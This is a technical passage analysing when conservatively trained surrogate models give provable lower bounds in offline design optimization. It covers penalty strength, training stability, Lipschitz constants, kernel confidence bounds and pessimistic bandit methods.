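*Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (Duan and Wang, 2020) uses a restricted chi-square divergence, which compares two distributions only through the functions in a given class. Here, ‖Pr − 1‖² plays that role. When a policy's value is estimated from recorded behavior, the error depends sharply on this divergence, and no method can do much better. A large restricted divergence therefore makes the penalty stronger, but it also means the data are less informative about the quantity of interest.

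Restriction can make the divergence much smaller, because projecting a function never increases its norm. The next table shows the average reduction divided by α for three kinds of surrogate. It uses the earlier case of one recorded design, with Gaussian noise of equal width around that design and around the endpoint of the ascent.

| Distance moved | Linear | Quadratic | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
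| 1 width | 1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 2 widths | 4 | 12 | 53.6 |
| 3 widths | 9 | 49.5 | 8,102 |

If t is the squared distance in widths, the linear entry is t, the quadratic entry is t + t²/2, and higher powers of the input add further terms of the series for exp(t) − 1. For the robot body with sixty coordinates and noise of 0.25, the unrestricted divergence was about 10²⁶, but the restricted divergence for a linear surrogate is only 60. The restricted divergence is also a more realistic guide to the penalty's effect, because it describes a function the model can represent.

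### What a sufficiently large α means

The corrected formula makes "sufficiently large" precise. For fixed μ, the expected lower bound holds exactly when

α·‖Pr − 1‖² ≥ E_μ[Py] − E_μ[f].

The right-hand side is the average overestimate of the unpenalized fit at the ascent points. If it is zero or negative, any α works. A designer can compute the restricted divergence from the features, the data and the ascent points, but cannot compute the overestimate, so the threshold for α remains unknown without some outside bound on f.

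No α is large enough if the restricted divergence is zero and the unpenalized fit is too high. The restricted divergence is zero when the two kernel means are equal. For example, let f(x) = −x², with data at −1 and 1, and let the surrogate be a line with a bias. Both labels are −1, so the best fit is the constant −1. Since this fit is flat, an ascent that adds noise of +1 or −1 with equal probability ends at −2, 0 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. These points have the same mean as the data, so the penalty leaves the line unchanged at every α. The surrogate predicts −1 at these points, but their average true value is −2.

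Networks can represent more functions than a line can, so their restricted divergence is less likely to be exactly zero. It may still be small, in which case the required α is large, or the networks may learn the relevant difference too slowly for training to reach the minimum.

### When the ascent points respond to α

During training, μ is not fixed, so the restricted divergence and the unpenalized fit's overestimate at the ascent points both depend on α. In the last example, with data at 1 and 3, the slope settles at −1/(1 + α), and the ascent points lie 1/(1 + α) to the left of the data. The average underestimate is α/(1 + α)², which peaks at 0.25 when α = 1 and falls to 0.09 at α = 9. As in the two-cell example, a stronger penalty eventually reduces the underestimate because it moves the ascent points back toward the data.

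For a linear surrogate with a bias, the penalty's reduction, α·‖Pr − 1‖², is therefore at most a quarter of the improvement that the unpenalized surrogate would have predicted for its own ascent. In the example, that predicted improvement is 1, because the slope is −1 and the step has length 1.

A more general limit applies to any surrogate with an output bias, including an ordinary neural network. The penalty contributes α(1 − 1) = 0 to the gradient for the bias. When training has settled, the regression part of that gradient must therefore be zero too, which means that the average prediction over the data equals the average label. An ascent without noise, with small enough steps, never lowers a prediction. Together these give

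E_μ[f̂] ≥ E_D[f̂] = E_D[y],

where D is the distribution of starting designs. However large α is, the average prediction at the ascent points cannot fall below the average recorded value. (The same holds with D̄ in place of D if the ascents start from smoothed data.)

So when training settles, the surrogate can be a lower bound in expectation only if the ascent points are truly at least as good, on average, as the designs they started from. If the search makes designs worse, which is the case a designer would worry about most, the surrogate overestimates them at every α. This result does not require a fixed kernel or a wide network.

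Suppose the data are still at 1 and 3 with labels −1 and −3, but the true objective is now piecewise linear, rising from −2 at x = 0 to −1 at x = 1, falling to −4 at x = 2, and rising to −3 at x = 3. The fitted line slopes down, so the ascent moves left from both designs, although the true values fall in that direction. At α = 1 the ascent points are again 0.5 and 2.5, where the true values are −1.5 and −3.5, an average of −2.5. The average prediction is still −1.75, which is too high by 0.75. At α = 9 the points are only 0.1 from the data, and the average overestimate is 0.11. It approaches zero as α grows but stays positive.

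If the ascent points are fixed, increasing α can lower the average prediction at them without limit whenever the restricted divergence is positive. This need not hold when the points change during training, because once the network has learned to predict low values at one set of ascent points, the search no longer leads there.

### Whether training settles

Proposition 1 assumes that the surrogate converges as training continues. Regression on fixed data usually converges under standard conditions, but convergence is less certain when the ascent points move.

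*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies training on data that depend on the model. In one of its examples, a bank charges high interest to customers it considers likely to default, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if it minimizes the loss on the data it induces. In conservative training, a surrogate is stable if it minimizes the conservative objective for its own ascent points.

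Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated full retraining converges to a unique stable model if εβ/γ < 1. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution moves per unit change in the parameters. The smoothness β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that retraining has no convergence guarantee if any of the three assumptions fails.

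The counterexample f̂(x) = wx shows what this means for α. The ascent point moves by 1 per unit of w, so ε = 1. The curvature is γ = 4, and the gradient changes by α per unit movement of the ascent point. This is the part of β that matters for retraining, so the condition becomes α < 4. Calculating the retraining directly confirms it:

w_new = −1 − (α/4)·w_old.

Starting from w = −1, the slope alternates between −1 and 0 forever when α = 4. When α = 8, it goes to 1, then −3, then 5, and diverges.

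Trabucco and colleagues' algorithm is more stable because it takes one gradient step between ascents instead of retraining completely. At α = 8 with η = 0.1, the slope converges to −1/3, and the example converges for any η below 2/(4 + α). A larger penalty therefore requires a smaller learning rate, so the assumptions of a "sufficiently large" penalty and a "small learning rate" are not independent.

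Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which minimizes the loss while accounting for its own influence on the data. In the counterexample, also differentiating through the ascent would produce an optimal surrogate. This doubles the penalty's effect on the slope, so at α = 4 the slope becomes −1/3 instead of −0.5. The overestimate rises from 0.75 to 1.11, so treating the ascent points as fixed does not cause the error.

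For more complicated models there may be no stable surrogate. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, repeat an example in which a model with one parameter θ has to predict a number that is 0 when θ is above ½ and 1 otherwise. Because the number jumps at ½, retraining alternates between 0 and 1, and no value of θ is stable. Gradient ascent on Trabucco and colleagues' network can jump in a similar way. The network uses leaky ReLU units, whose slope changes abruptly at zero, so a small change in the parameters can send the search in another direction. Farina and Perdomo report that even without jumps, finding a single stable model is computationally hard in general once εβ/γ is well above 1.

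Their own result avoids these obstacles by choosing a model at random from those produced during training. If the loss is convex in the parameters, gradient descent makes this mixture approximately stable, however the data distribution depends on the model. The conservative objective is convex for a surrogate that is linear in its parameters, so the result could apply in the NTK regime if the parameters stay within a bounded range. For networks outside that regime, *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that retraining can converge without a convex loss, under a different assumption about how the distribution depends on the model. Nobody seems to have checked whether that assumption holds for gradient ascent on a surrogate.

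Beckham and Pal consider conservative training a special kind of contrastive divergence, which has the same difficulty. In *On the Convergence Properties of Contrastive Divergence*, Sutskever and Tieleman (2010) proved for a simple class of energy-based models that the contrastive divergence update is not the gradient of any function, so training does not steadily reduce a single quantity. They constructed an artificial regularizer that makes the update cycle forever, but also proved that a fixed point exists for a large class of regularizers. The conservative update is also not a gradient when the surrogate is curved. For f̂(x) = wx + cx² and one ascent step from x to x′, the effect of c on the update for w is proportional to x, while the effect of w on the update for c is proportional to x′. If the update were a gradient, these two effects would be equal.

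Stability would not be enough to guarantee the lower bound. In the counterexample, training with small steps converges to the only stable surrogate, and that surrogate overestimates the objective. If training cycles instead of converging, the average label still limits how low the predictions at the ascent points can be on average. Each gradient-descent step changes the output bias by −η times the difference between the average prediction over the data and the average label. If the bias stays bounded, that difference must average zero over a long training run. At every step, the predictions at the ascent points are on average at least as high as those over the data, so their average over the run is no lower than the average label.

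## Lipschitz constants: what they guarantee and how large they are

An output bias limits how low a surrogate's predictions can go on average. Proposition 1 also contains a limit at each individual input, in the first entry of its maximum. For every recorded design x₀ and every input x,

f̂(x) ≥ f̂(x₀) − L̂‖x − x₀‖.

This inequality follows from the definition of L̂, and its right-hand side is a lower bound on the prediction. Without such a bound, the penalty could lower predictions without limit at inputs that the data do not constrain. If L̂ = 3 and the surrogate predicts 1 at a recorded design, its prediction at distance 2 from that design cannot be below −5.

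A floor on the surrogate's predictions can also prevent them from being a lower bound on the objective. Suppose a recorded design has value 0, the objective falls by 2 per unit of distance from it, and the surrogate matches that value but has L̂ = 1. At distance 1, the surrogate's prediction cannot be below −1, although the true value is −2. To exclude this case, Trabucco and colleagues assume that L̂ is much larger than L.

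The assumption does what they want for a prediction that rests exactly on the floor. Let d be the distance from x₀ to x, and suppose the surrogate fits x₀ exactly. If L̂ ≥ L, then

f̂(x) = f(x₀) − L̂d ≤ f(x₀) − Ld ≤ f(x),

where the last step is the definition of L. If the surrogate is too high by e at x₀, the argument needs (L̂ − L)d ≥ e, so it covers only inputs at a distance of at least e/(L̂ − L). Errors of this kind are likely, since conservative training raises predictions at recorded designs. With e = 0.5 and L = 1, the required distance is 0.125 for L̂ = 5 but 5 for L̂ = 1.1.

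This argument guarantees nothing about predictions above the floor. A surrogate that fits x₀ can rise by L̂d while the objective falls by Ld, so it can overestimate by as much as (L + L̂)d. Increasing L̂ therefore allows larger errors above the floor, even though it makes predictions on the floor safer.

Ordinary training also doesn't enforce the floor. Trabucco and colleagues derive it by assuming that the surrogate stays L̂-Lipschitz after each training step, but gradient descent applies only the second entry of the maximum. In the earlier line example, one penalty step changed the prediction at x by −0.2x. Suppose the recorded designs lie at x = 1, L̂ is 1, and the slope before the step is −0.9. The step changes the slope to −1.1, so the prediction falls by 2.2 between x = 1 and x = 3. The floor allows a fall of only 2, so the formula in Proposition 1 gives a value 0.2 higher than training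 does.

We could instead set L̂ to the surrogate's Lipschitz constant after each step. The inequality then always holds, but L̂ may grow during training, which would reduce the lower bound.

### The best lower bound from a Lipschitz constant alone

A designer who knows L can get a pointwise lower bound without training anything. If the recorded values are exact, each recorded design puts a floor under the true objective, and the highest of these floors is

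ℓ(x) = maxᵢ (yᵢ − L‖x − xᵢ‖).

This function is the lower Lipschitz envelope of the data. Suppose L = 2 and the data are (0, 1) and (1, 1.5). At x = 2, the first point gives 1 − 4 = −3 and the second gives 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the true value is at least −0.5. The same reasoning with plus signs shows it is at most 3.5.

The envelope ℓ is the best lower bound that follows from L and the data. It is L-Lipschitz because it is a maximum of L-Lipschitz functions. It also passes through every recorded pair, since no other design's floor can exceed yⱼ at xⱼ if the data come from an L-Lipschitz objective. The envelope could therefore be the true objective, in which case any bound higher than ℓ at some input would be too high there.

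Maximizing the envelope never yields a new design. Every term in the maximum satisfies yᵢ − L‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ yᵢ ≤ y_max, where y_max is the best recorded value, so ℓ(x) never exceeds y_max. It equals y_max at every recorded design with that value and, if L > 0, is strictly lower everywhere else. In the example, the maximum is 1.5 at x = 1.

This limit applies to every method because the envelope ℓ could be the true objective. In that case no design beats the best recorded one, so L and the data alone cannot guarantee an improvement. Fitting a neural network does not remove the limit. Suppose a surrogate f̂ fits the data exactly and has a known Lipschitz constant L̂. For any recorded design xᵢ, subtracting (L + L̂)‖x − xᵢ‖ from f̂(x) gives a valid lower bound on the objective at x. But f̂(x) − L̂‖x − xᵢ‖ is at most yᵢ, so this bound is at most yᵢ − L‖x − xᵢ‖, which is never above ℓ(x). A network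 can improve on the envelope only if the objective has further regularity that the network captures.

If conservative training made every prediction as low as possible while the surrogate still fitted the data, the surrogate would become the envelope with L̂ in place of L. A search that started from the best recorded design would then stay there.

### What a limit on curvature adds

A bound on how fast the gradient changes is enough to guarantee an improvement in some cases. Suppose that

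‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖ ≤ M‖x − x′‖

for all x and x′. If the objective has gradient g at a recorded design x₀, its value elsewhere is at least

f(x₀) + g · (x − x₀) − ½M‖x − x₀‖².

The linear term is the rise expected from the slope, and the quadratic term subtracts the largest reduction that curvature can cause. This bound is highest at x₀ + g/M, where it exceeds f(x₀) by ‖g‖²/(2M). With a slope of 1 and M = 2, a step of 0.5 guarantees an improvement of 0.25.

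The dataset contains values, not gradients, so the designer has to infer the slope from nearby designs. In one dimension, let two designs be a distance h apart, and let s be the slope of the line between their values. The true slope at the second design is at least s − Mh/2. For the data (0, 1) and (1, 1.5), s is 0.5 and h is 1. If M = 0.5, the slope at x = 1 is at least 0.25, so for a further move of t to the right,

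f(1 + t) ≥ 1.5 + 0.25t − 0.25t².

The bound is highest at t = 0.5, where it guarantees a value of at least 1.5625. This is a small improvement on 1.5, but no value of L could have guaranteed any improvement. At M = 1, the guaranteed slope is zero, so there is no guaranteed improvement.

Closely spaced data help most because the uncertainty in the slope is proportional to h. In sixty dimensions, estimating the full gradient requires at least sixty-one suitably placed, closely spaced designs, which few datasets contain. But the designer doesn't always need the full gradient. The earlier objective f(x) = x₁ − x₂² has M = 2, although it has no finite Lipschitz constant on the whole plane. If the data lie densely along the line x₂ = 0, they determine the slope in the x₁ direction, which is 1. The designer can then move 0.5 along this line from the origin with a guaranteed gain of 0.25. The data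 do not determine the slope in the x₂ direction, so the bound guarantees no gain from moving that way.

### Why data cannot bound L from above

The envelope requires a value for L, and the obvious estimate is the steepest slope between any two recorded designs:

max |yᵢ − yⱼ| / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

With exact measurements, this is a lower limit on L, since the objective must be at least this steep somewhere. The two-point example gives 0.5, even though we assumed L = 2. With noisy measurements, it may exceed L. If two designs are 0.01 apart and their measurement errors are +0.1 and −0.1, the errors alone produce a slope of 20.

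A finite dataset cannot give an upper limit on L. If a function fits the data, we can add a narrow spike between the recorded designs that drops to zero before it reaches any of them, and the new function fits equally well. A spike of height 1 and radius 0.001 has a slope of 1,000, and a narrower spike of the same height is steeper. Any upper limit on L must therefore come from knowledge about the problem that is not in the dataset.

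More data may not improve an estimate of the Lipschitz constant if all the designs lie on the same surface. In the example of f(x) = x₁ − x₂² with every design at x₂ = 0, no recorded slope exceeds 1, but the true constant in the strip that the search crossed is about 5.1. If a designer uses L = 1 and the data include the design (2.5, 0), with value 2.5, the lower envelope at (2.5, 2.5) is at least 2.5 − 2.5 = 0, but the true value there is −3.75. With L = 5.1, the same design gives a lower bound of −10.25, which is valid but very pessimistic.

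Extreme-value statistics can improve on the largest observed slope. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) describes CLEVER, which samples gradient lengths at many inputs near a given one and fits a distribution to their maximum. The upper end of the fitted distribution is the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. CLEVER was designed for networks, whose gradients can be computed at any input. A designer could try something similar with the slopes between pairs of recorded designs, but the estimate would depend on those pairs being representative of the region the search explores, and it would miss the steep direction in the example above.

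Some problems have a known upper limit on L. If a protein's score lies between 0 and 1 and different sequences are at least one mutation apart, then L is at most 1 per mutation. This limit is certain but has no practical use, because a recorded score of 0.9 guarantees only that a sequence one mutation away scores at least −0.1, and all scores are already known to be at least 0. Other objectives may jump, for instance when a slightly longer leg makes a robot fall over, and then no finite L exists. Trabucco and colleagues say that encouraging a smooth surrogate may fail when the objective is not smooth.

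### How large the constants of real networks are

The surrogate's constant L̂ is easier to study because we know the network's weights. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W has a Lipschitz constant equal to the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Most activation functions have a constant of 1, including the leaky ReLU units in Trabucco and colleagues' network. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so with these activations L̂ is at most the product of the spectral norms. Their network has three weight matrices, so if each had a spectral norm of 5, L̂ would be at most 125.

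The product of the weight matrices' norms can be much larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because it is calculated as if every layer stretched the same signal as much as possible. For example, a network can compute |x| by adding two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1, but both weight matrices have norm √2, so the product is 2. Ten copies of this network in a row still compute |x|, but the product is 1,024.

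Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every network. According to Luo and colleagues, even a good approximation is out of reach under a standard assumption in complexity theory. They review several methods that trade accuracy against cost:

- SeqLip checks how well the direction that one layer stretches most lines up with the direction that the next layer stretches most. If these directions were random and independent, the product bound would shrink by a factor of about π for each pair of adjacent layers, or about 10 for three layers. In trained networks they are not independent.
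- LipSDP uses only the fact that the slope of an activation function lies between two known limits. This turns the problem into a semidefinite program, a convex optimization over matrices, whose solution is a certified upper bound.
- LipMIP computes the exact constant of a ReLU network by integer programming, but for two other measures of distance and not the straight-line distance in Proposition 1.

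Semidefinite programs require a lot of computation for large networks. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) addresses this problem and notes that ECLipsE-Fast, an existing method, scales much better than ECLipsE, its semidefinite counterpart.

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the product bound with the slopes that networks actually have. For a small classifier trained on points in a square, the steepest slope was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 among a million points sampled across the whole square, while the product bound was 389.1. For ResNet50, a large image classifier, the product bound exceeded the steepest observed slope by about forty orders of magnitude. Much of the excess comes from depth, since the bound was already around 10²⁷ before training.

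These results suggest that the steepest observed slope is usually the better guide, but the evidence comes from classifiers. In the small example, the slope was steepest near the boundaries between classes, which were close to the training points. A surrogate for offline optimization has no such boundaries, and gradient ascent follows steep directions away from the data. Khromov and Singh looked for steeper places in another image classifier by blending the thousand training images where the slope was steepest, and the slopes rose by less than a factor of two. But these blends lie between training images, while ascent points may lie well outside the data.

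A designer cannot determine L̂ from the untrained network either. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) gives a lower bound of order √d for ReLU networks with random weights and d inputs. It compares this with an upper bound from work on the NTK regime, which has the same order and does not depend on depth. The bounds are known to match for networks without biases whose width grows at least like d⁴. For sixty inputs, d⁴ is about 13 million, while Trabucco and colleagues' network has a width of 2,048.

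Training then makes networks steeper. In Khromov and Singh's experiments with fully connected networks, the steepest observed slope grew 63-fold during training at width 256 and 40-fold at width 65,536. They saw similar growth with squared-error training. A floor calculated from the initial network would therefore be far too high. The growth doesn't by itself show that the kernel changed, because a model that is linear in its parameters can also become steeper.

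Fortunately, a designer can do without L̂ when checking a finished search. The earlier limit on the overestimate at the returned design w contained the term (L + L̂) times the average distance d to the ascent points. The part with L̂ only limits how far f̂(w) can exceed the average prediction, and the designer can calculate that difference directly. Replacing it gives

f̂(w) − f(w) ≤ (f̂(w) − E_μ[f̂]) + (E_μ[f̂] − E_μ[f]) + L·d.

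The first bracket is now a known number. The second is the average error that Proposition 1 is about, and L is still unknown.

### Training with an enforced constant

Training can also keep L̂ below a chosen value. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, treated this limit as a constraint and enforced it with projected gradient methods, which move the weights back into the allowed set whenever a step takes them outside it.

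In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) divide current methods for limiting a network's Lipschitz constant into three groups. The first penalizes weight matrices that stretch their inputs too much, which only brings the network close to the limit. The second computes each weight matrix from unconstrained parameters with a formula that always gives an allowed matrix, for example by dividing a matrix by its spectral norm. The third starts with orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, and keeps them orthogonal during training. The last two enforce the limit exactly, apart from numerical error. Most of these methods produce a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and multiplying its output by L̂ changes the limit to L̂.

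Standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Brau and colleagues explain that attention multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its slope can grow without limit. A surrogate with standard attention might therefore have no floor. This doesn't affect Trabucco and colleagues' network, which is fully connected.

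The accuracy a network loses under a Lipschitz constraint depends strongly on its architecture. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, modified attention to make it Lipschitz and trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text. With a bound below 10, accuracy was 21.2%, against 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. The constrained model matched the ordinary one only when the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. This bound is again a product over layers and is far from the network's typical behavior. On one large batch of text, the largest internal value was 160 in the constrained model and 148,480 in the ordinary one.

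Simple networks lose much less. Newhouse and colleagues also trained two fully connected image classifiers that both reached about 45% accuracy, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. Surrogates like Trabucco and colleagues' are closer to these networks than to transformers. Large models can also work well under an exact constraint if their architecture suits it. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) replaced both attention and convolution with operations that preserve length, and scaled image classifiers with a constant of 1 to between one and two billion parameters. On the ImageNet benchmark, the share of images that a model provably classifies correctly even under small changes improved by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models.

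*Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a case in which ordinary training does limit L̂. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, if gradient descent on the squared error converges and the data are rich enough, the Lipschitz constant is almost surely below a bound that depends on the data. The data are rich enough, roughly, when the training points that activate the same hidden unit vary in every direction. Designs on a thin sheet don't vary in every direction, which is why the slope c in the two-coordinate example remained arbitrary.

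Enforcing L̂ would ensure that the floor in Proposition 1 holds, but it is hard to reconcile with the other assumptions. Work on robust classifiers aims for a small constant, whereas Proposition 1 requires L̂ to be much larger than an unknown L. Exact enforcement also conflicts with the NTK regime. A model that is linear in its parameters can become arbitrarily steep if the parameters move far enough, as the line wx + b does when w grows. Unless the model's slope does not depend on its parameters, no fixed L̂ holds for all parameter values, so both assumptions can hold only while the parameters stay within a limited range.

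### Penalties on sensitivity to the parameters

Two recent methods for offline optimization penalize how much a network's predictions change when its parameters change, whereas L̂ measures how much they change when the input changes.

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, introduce a method called IGNITE. They define a surrogate's sharpness as the largest change in its average prediction when its parameters move by a distance of at most ρ. For small ρ, the sharpness on the dataset is approximately

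ρ·‖m_D‖,

where m_D is the average parameter gradient over the recorded designs, the same kernel mean as before but without smoothing. Training then minimizes the regression error while keeping this quantity below a chosen limit.

A small ‖m_D‖ does not imply a small L̂. For the line f̂(x) = wx + b with data centered at zero, m_D is (0, 1), so its length is 1 whether the slope is 0 or 1,000.

IGNITE may still help conservative training by shortening m_D̄, the kernel mean of the data. The penalty can raise the average prediction over the ascent points only when m_μ is shorter than m_D̄, so shortening m_D̄ makes this condition harder to meet. But IGNITE might also shorten m_μ, in which case this benefit would not be guaranteed.

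The main theorem for IGNITE bounds sharpness over the whole input space by a multiple of the sharpness on the dataset plus a term of order √(p·ln(n‖ω‖²)/n), where p is the number of parameters, ω is the list of their values, and n is the number of recorded designs. Dao and colleagues treat the extra term as negligible when n is large enough. Trabucco and colleagues' network for the robot body has about 4.3 million parameters, and the dataset has 25,009 designs, so √(p/n) alone is about 13, and the logarithm makes the term larger. With a term this large, the theorem does not establish that low sharpness on the dataset implies low sharpness elsewhere.

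If some change of length at most ρ turned the surrogate into the true objective, the surrogate's average prediction over the input space would differ from the average true value by at most the surrogate's sharpness over that space. Subtracting that sharpness from every prediction would then make the average prediction a lower bound on the average true value. But nobody knows how large ρ has to be, and the bound would not apply to the average over the ascent points.

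For an earlier method, BOSS, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024, *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity*) define sensitivity as the probability that Gaussian noise in the parameters changes the average prediction over the dataset by at least a threshold a. They prove that if this probability is at least 1 − δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ some recorded design's prediction changes by at least a, and the predictions at all recorded designs within a/(4K) of it change by at least a/2. Here K is the largest Lipschitz constant among the perturbed surrogates.

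The second part holds because the change is a difference between two K-Lipschitz functions, so it varies by at most 2K per unit of distance. With a = 1 and K = 100, the neighborhood has a radius of only 0.0025. Strictly, K is infinite even for a line, because Gaussian noise can make the slope arbitrarily large, but the argument also works with the larger of the two compared surrogates' Lipschitz constants. The result shows that a highly sensitive surrogate is fragile near some recorded design, but not that a surrogate with low sensitivity is accurate or that its errors are underestimates.

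In experiments, adding either penalty to existing offline optimization methods often led to better designs, with gains of up to 9.6% for IGNITE. These gains are in the true values of the proposed designs, so they do not measure whether the surrogates overestimated those values.

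## Other ways to obtain a provable lower bound

The Lipschitz envelope lies below the true objective at every input, but it never exceeds the best recorded value. Other methods assume more about the objective or provide a different kind of guarantee, and some can certify an improvement over that value.

### Kernel confidence bounds

Suppose the true objective is linear in known features, f(x) = θ·φ(x), where φ(x) is the feature vector and θ is an unknown coefficient vector with Euclidean norm at most B. The features define a kernel, k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′), and f has norm at most B in the kernel's function space. In the NTK regime, the features are the network's parameter gradients. If the network's output starts at zero everywhere, its parameters need to move a distance of at most B to reproduce f.

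If the recorded values are exact, a lower bound takes a few lines to derive. Let θ̂ be the shortest list of coefficients that fits the data, and let f̂(x) = θ̂·φ(x). Split φ(x) into a combination of the recorded designs' features and a remainder perpendicular to all of them, and let s(x) be the length of the remainder. Since θ and θ̂ give the same values at every recorded design, θ − θ̂ is perpendicular to the recorded features, and only the remainder matters:

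|f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ ‖θ − θ̂‖·s(x).

The shortest fit θ̂ is itself a combination of recorded features, so it is perpendicular to θ − θ̂. By Pythagoras, ‖θ − θ̂‖² = ‖θ‖² − ‖θ̂‖², which is at most B² − ‖θ̂‖². Therefore

f(x) ≥ f̂(x) − √(B² − ‖θ̂‖²)·s(x) ≥ f̂(x) − B·s(x).

The last expression is the usual kernel confidence bound, where s(x) is the uncertainty at x. This uncertainty is zero at recorded designs, and a designer can compute it from kernel values alone.

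The line f(x) = wx + b has kernel xx′ + 1. With one recorded design at x = 2 and value 1, the shortest exact fit is w = 0.4 and b = 0.2, with length 0.447, and the uncertainty is |x − 2|/√5. At x = 3 the prediction is 1.4 and the uncertainty is 0.447. If B = 0.5, the usual bound gives 1.18 and the sharper one gives 1.3. A direct check confirms the sharper bound. The lines through (2, 1) with w² + b² ≤ 0.25 have slopes between 0.3 and 0.5, so the value at x = 3 is at least 1.3, a guaranteed improvement on the recorded value of 1. If B = 1, the slope could be as low as 0, so no improvement is guaranteed.

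The kernel bound also handles the two-coordinate example in which gradient ascent failed, where f(x) = x₁ − x₂² and all the data lie at x₂ = 0. With features x₁, x₂ and x₂², θ has length √2. At (2.5, 2.5), where the true value is −3.75, the sharper bound gives −4.23. A search that maximizes this bound increases x₁ and leaves x₂ at zero, where the bound is exact. But if the designer omits the feature x₂², the bound with B = √2 is 0 at the same point, which is far too high.

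As with L, the data give only a lower limit on B, which is the smallest norm of any function that fits them. A richer kernel makes it more plausible that f belongs to the function space but does not supply a value for B. *Sample Complexity and Overparameterization Bounds for Temporal Difference Learning* (Cayci, Satpathi and colleagues, 2021) notes that functions in the NTK's space can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, but the norm required depends on how accurate the approximation has to be.

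Noisy measurements call for a regularized fit and a slightly different uncertainty,

u(x) = √(φ(x)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(x)), with Λ = λI + Σᵢ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where λ > 0 sets the strength of the regularization. For a design unrelated to all others, with k(x, x) = 1 and n repeated measurements, u(x) is 1/√(λ + n). The bound becomes f̂(x) − β·u(x), where β must cover both the norm of the objective and the noise.

### Lower confidence bounds from neural networks

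*Offline Neural Contextual Bandits* (Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) applies this formula to a network during training. In a contextual bandit, an agent sees a situation, chooses one of a fixed number of actions and receives a single reward. The paper's method, NeuraLCB, takes one training step per record and uses the current network's gradient, divided by √m, as φ(x), where m is the network's width. In each situation, it chooses the action with the highest lower bound.

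Their theorem bounds the policy's shortfall, or how much less reward it earns on average than the best policy. For n records, the stated bound is κ√(d̃/n), up to logarithmic factors. The effective dimension d̃ is roughly the number of directions in which the data vary under the kernel. The coverage constant κ limits how much more often the best policy chooses an action than the recorded behavior did.

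This coverage requirement fits offline optimization poorly. A designer's best policy is to build the best design every time, so κ is at least one divided by that design's frequency in the data. Designers usually search because the best design isn't in the data, and in that case κ is infinite.

The proof also requires an extremely wide network. One condition makes m grow at least like n¹⁰, so a thousand records require on the order of 10³⁰ hidden units per layer. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the experiments, which used 20 or 100 units and up to 15,000 records, approximated Λ by its diagonal, and chose β by trying several values. On the real-world datasets, NeuraLCB still did much better than the same network without the penalty.

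The theorem may need correction. In its formula, β shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. With n = 1,000, m = 10³⁰ and the other constants near 1, β is about 10⁻¹², so the lower bound almost equals the network's prediction. One step in the proof of the limit on the shortfall appears to drop a factor of √m. Restoring it would make the penalty substantial, but the limit would then grow with n.

### Pessimism from perturbed rewards

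*VIPeR* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2023) trains M networks, each on the recorded rewards plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and takes the lowest of their predictions instead of computing u(x). It also adds noise to the regularization term.

In a linear model, the noise makes each network's prediction at x vary around the unperturbed one with a standard deviation of at least σ·u(x). A normal variable has a 16% chance of falling at least one standard deviation below its mean, so with enough networks the lowest prediction almost certainly does. If σ is at least the β of the confidence bound, this drop is at least as large as the error the bound allows. For a single input, 18 networks give a probability of 95%. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so about 260 networks would cover all 2⁶⁰ corners of a sixty-dimensional box at once. However,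 the proof assumes a finite set of inputs, while gradient ascent moves through a continuum.

Lemma C.1, the key step, is closer to what a designer wants than the theorem on the shortfall. For a problem with a single decision, it implies that with high probability the lowest prediction is at most f(x) + ι at every input x in the finite set, where ι is a small error that vanishes as width grows. Apart from ι, this is a pointwise lower bound on the true objective. Theorem 1 then bounds the shortfall by a multiple of the uncertainty at the best design, which can be finite even if that design isn't in the data. The explicit rate in Theorem 2 again depends on a κ that would be infinite.

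The constants make this guarantee weak. Suppose ten unrelated designs have scores between 0 and 1, and the dataset has 100 noisy measurements of each. With δ = 0.05 and B = √10, the largest norm that ten such scores can have, σ is about 19. The uncertainty u(x) is about 0.1, so the lowest prediction is at least 1.9 below the unperturbed one. VIPeR replaces negative estimates with 0, so the guaranteed lower bound on each score is just 0. By comparison, the average of 100 measurements with noise of standard deviation 0.5 would typically be off by 0.05.

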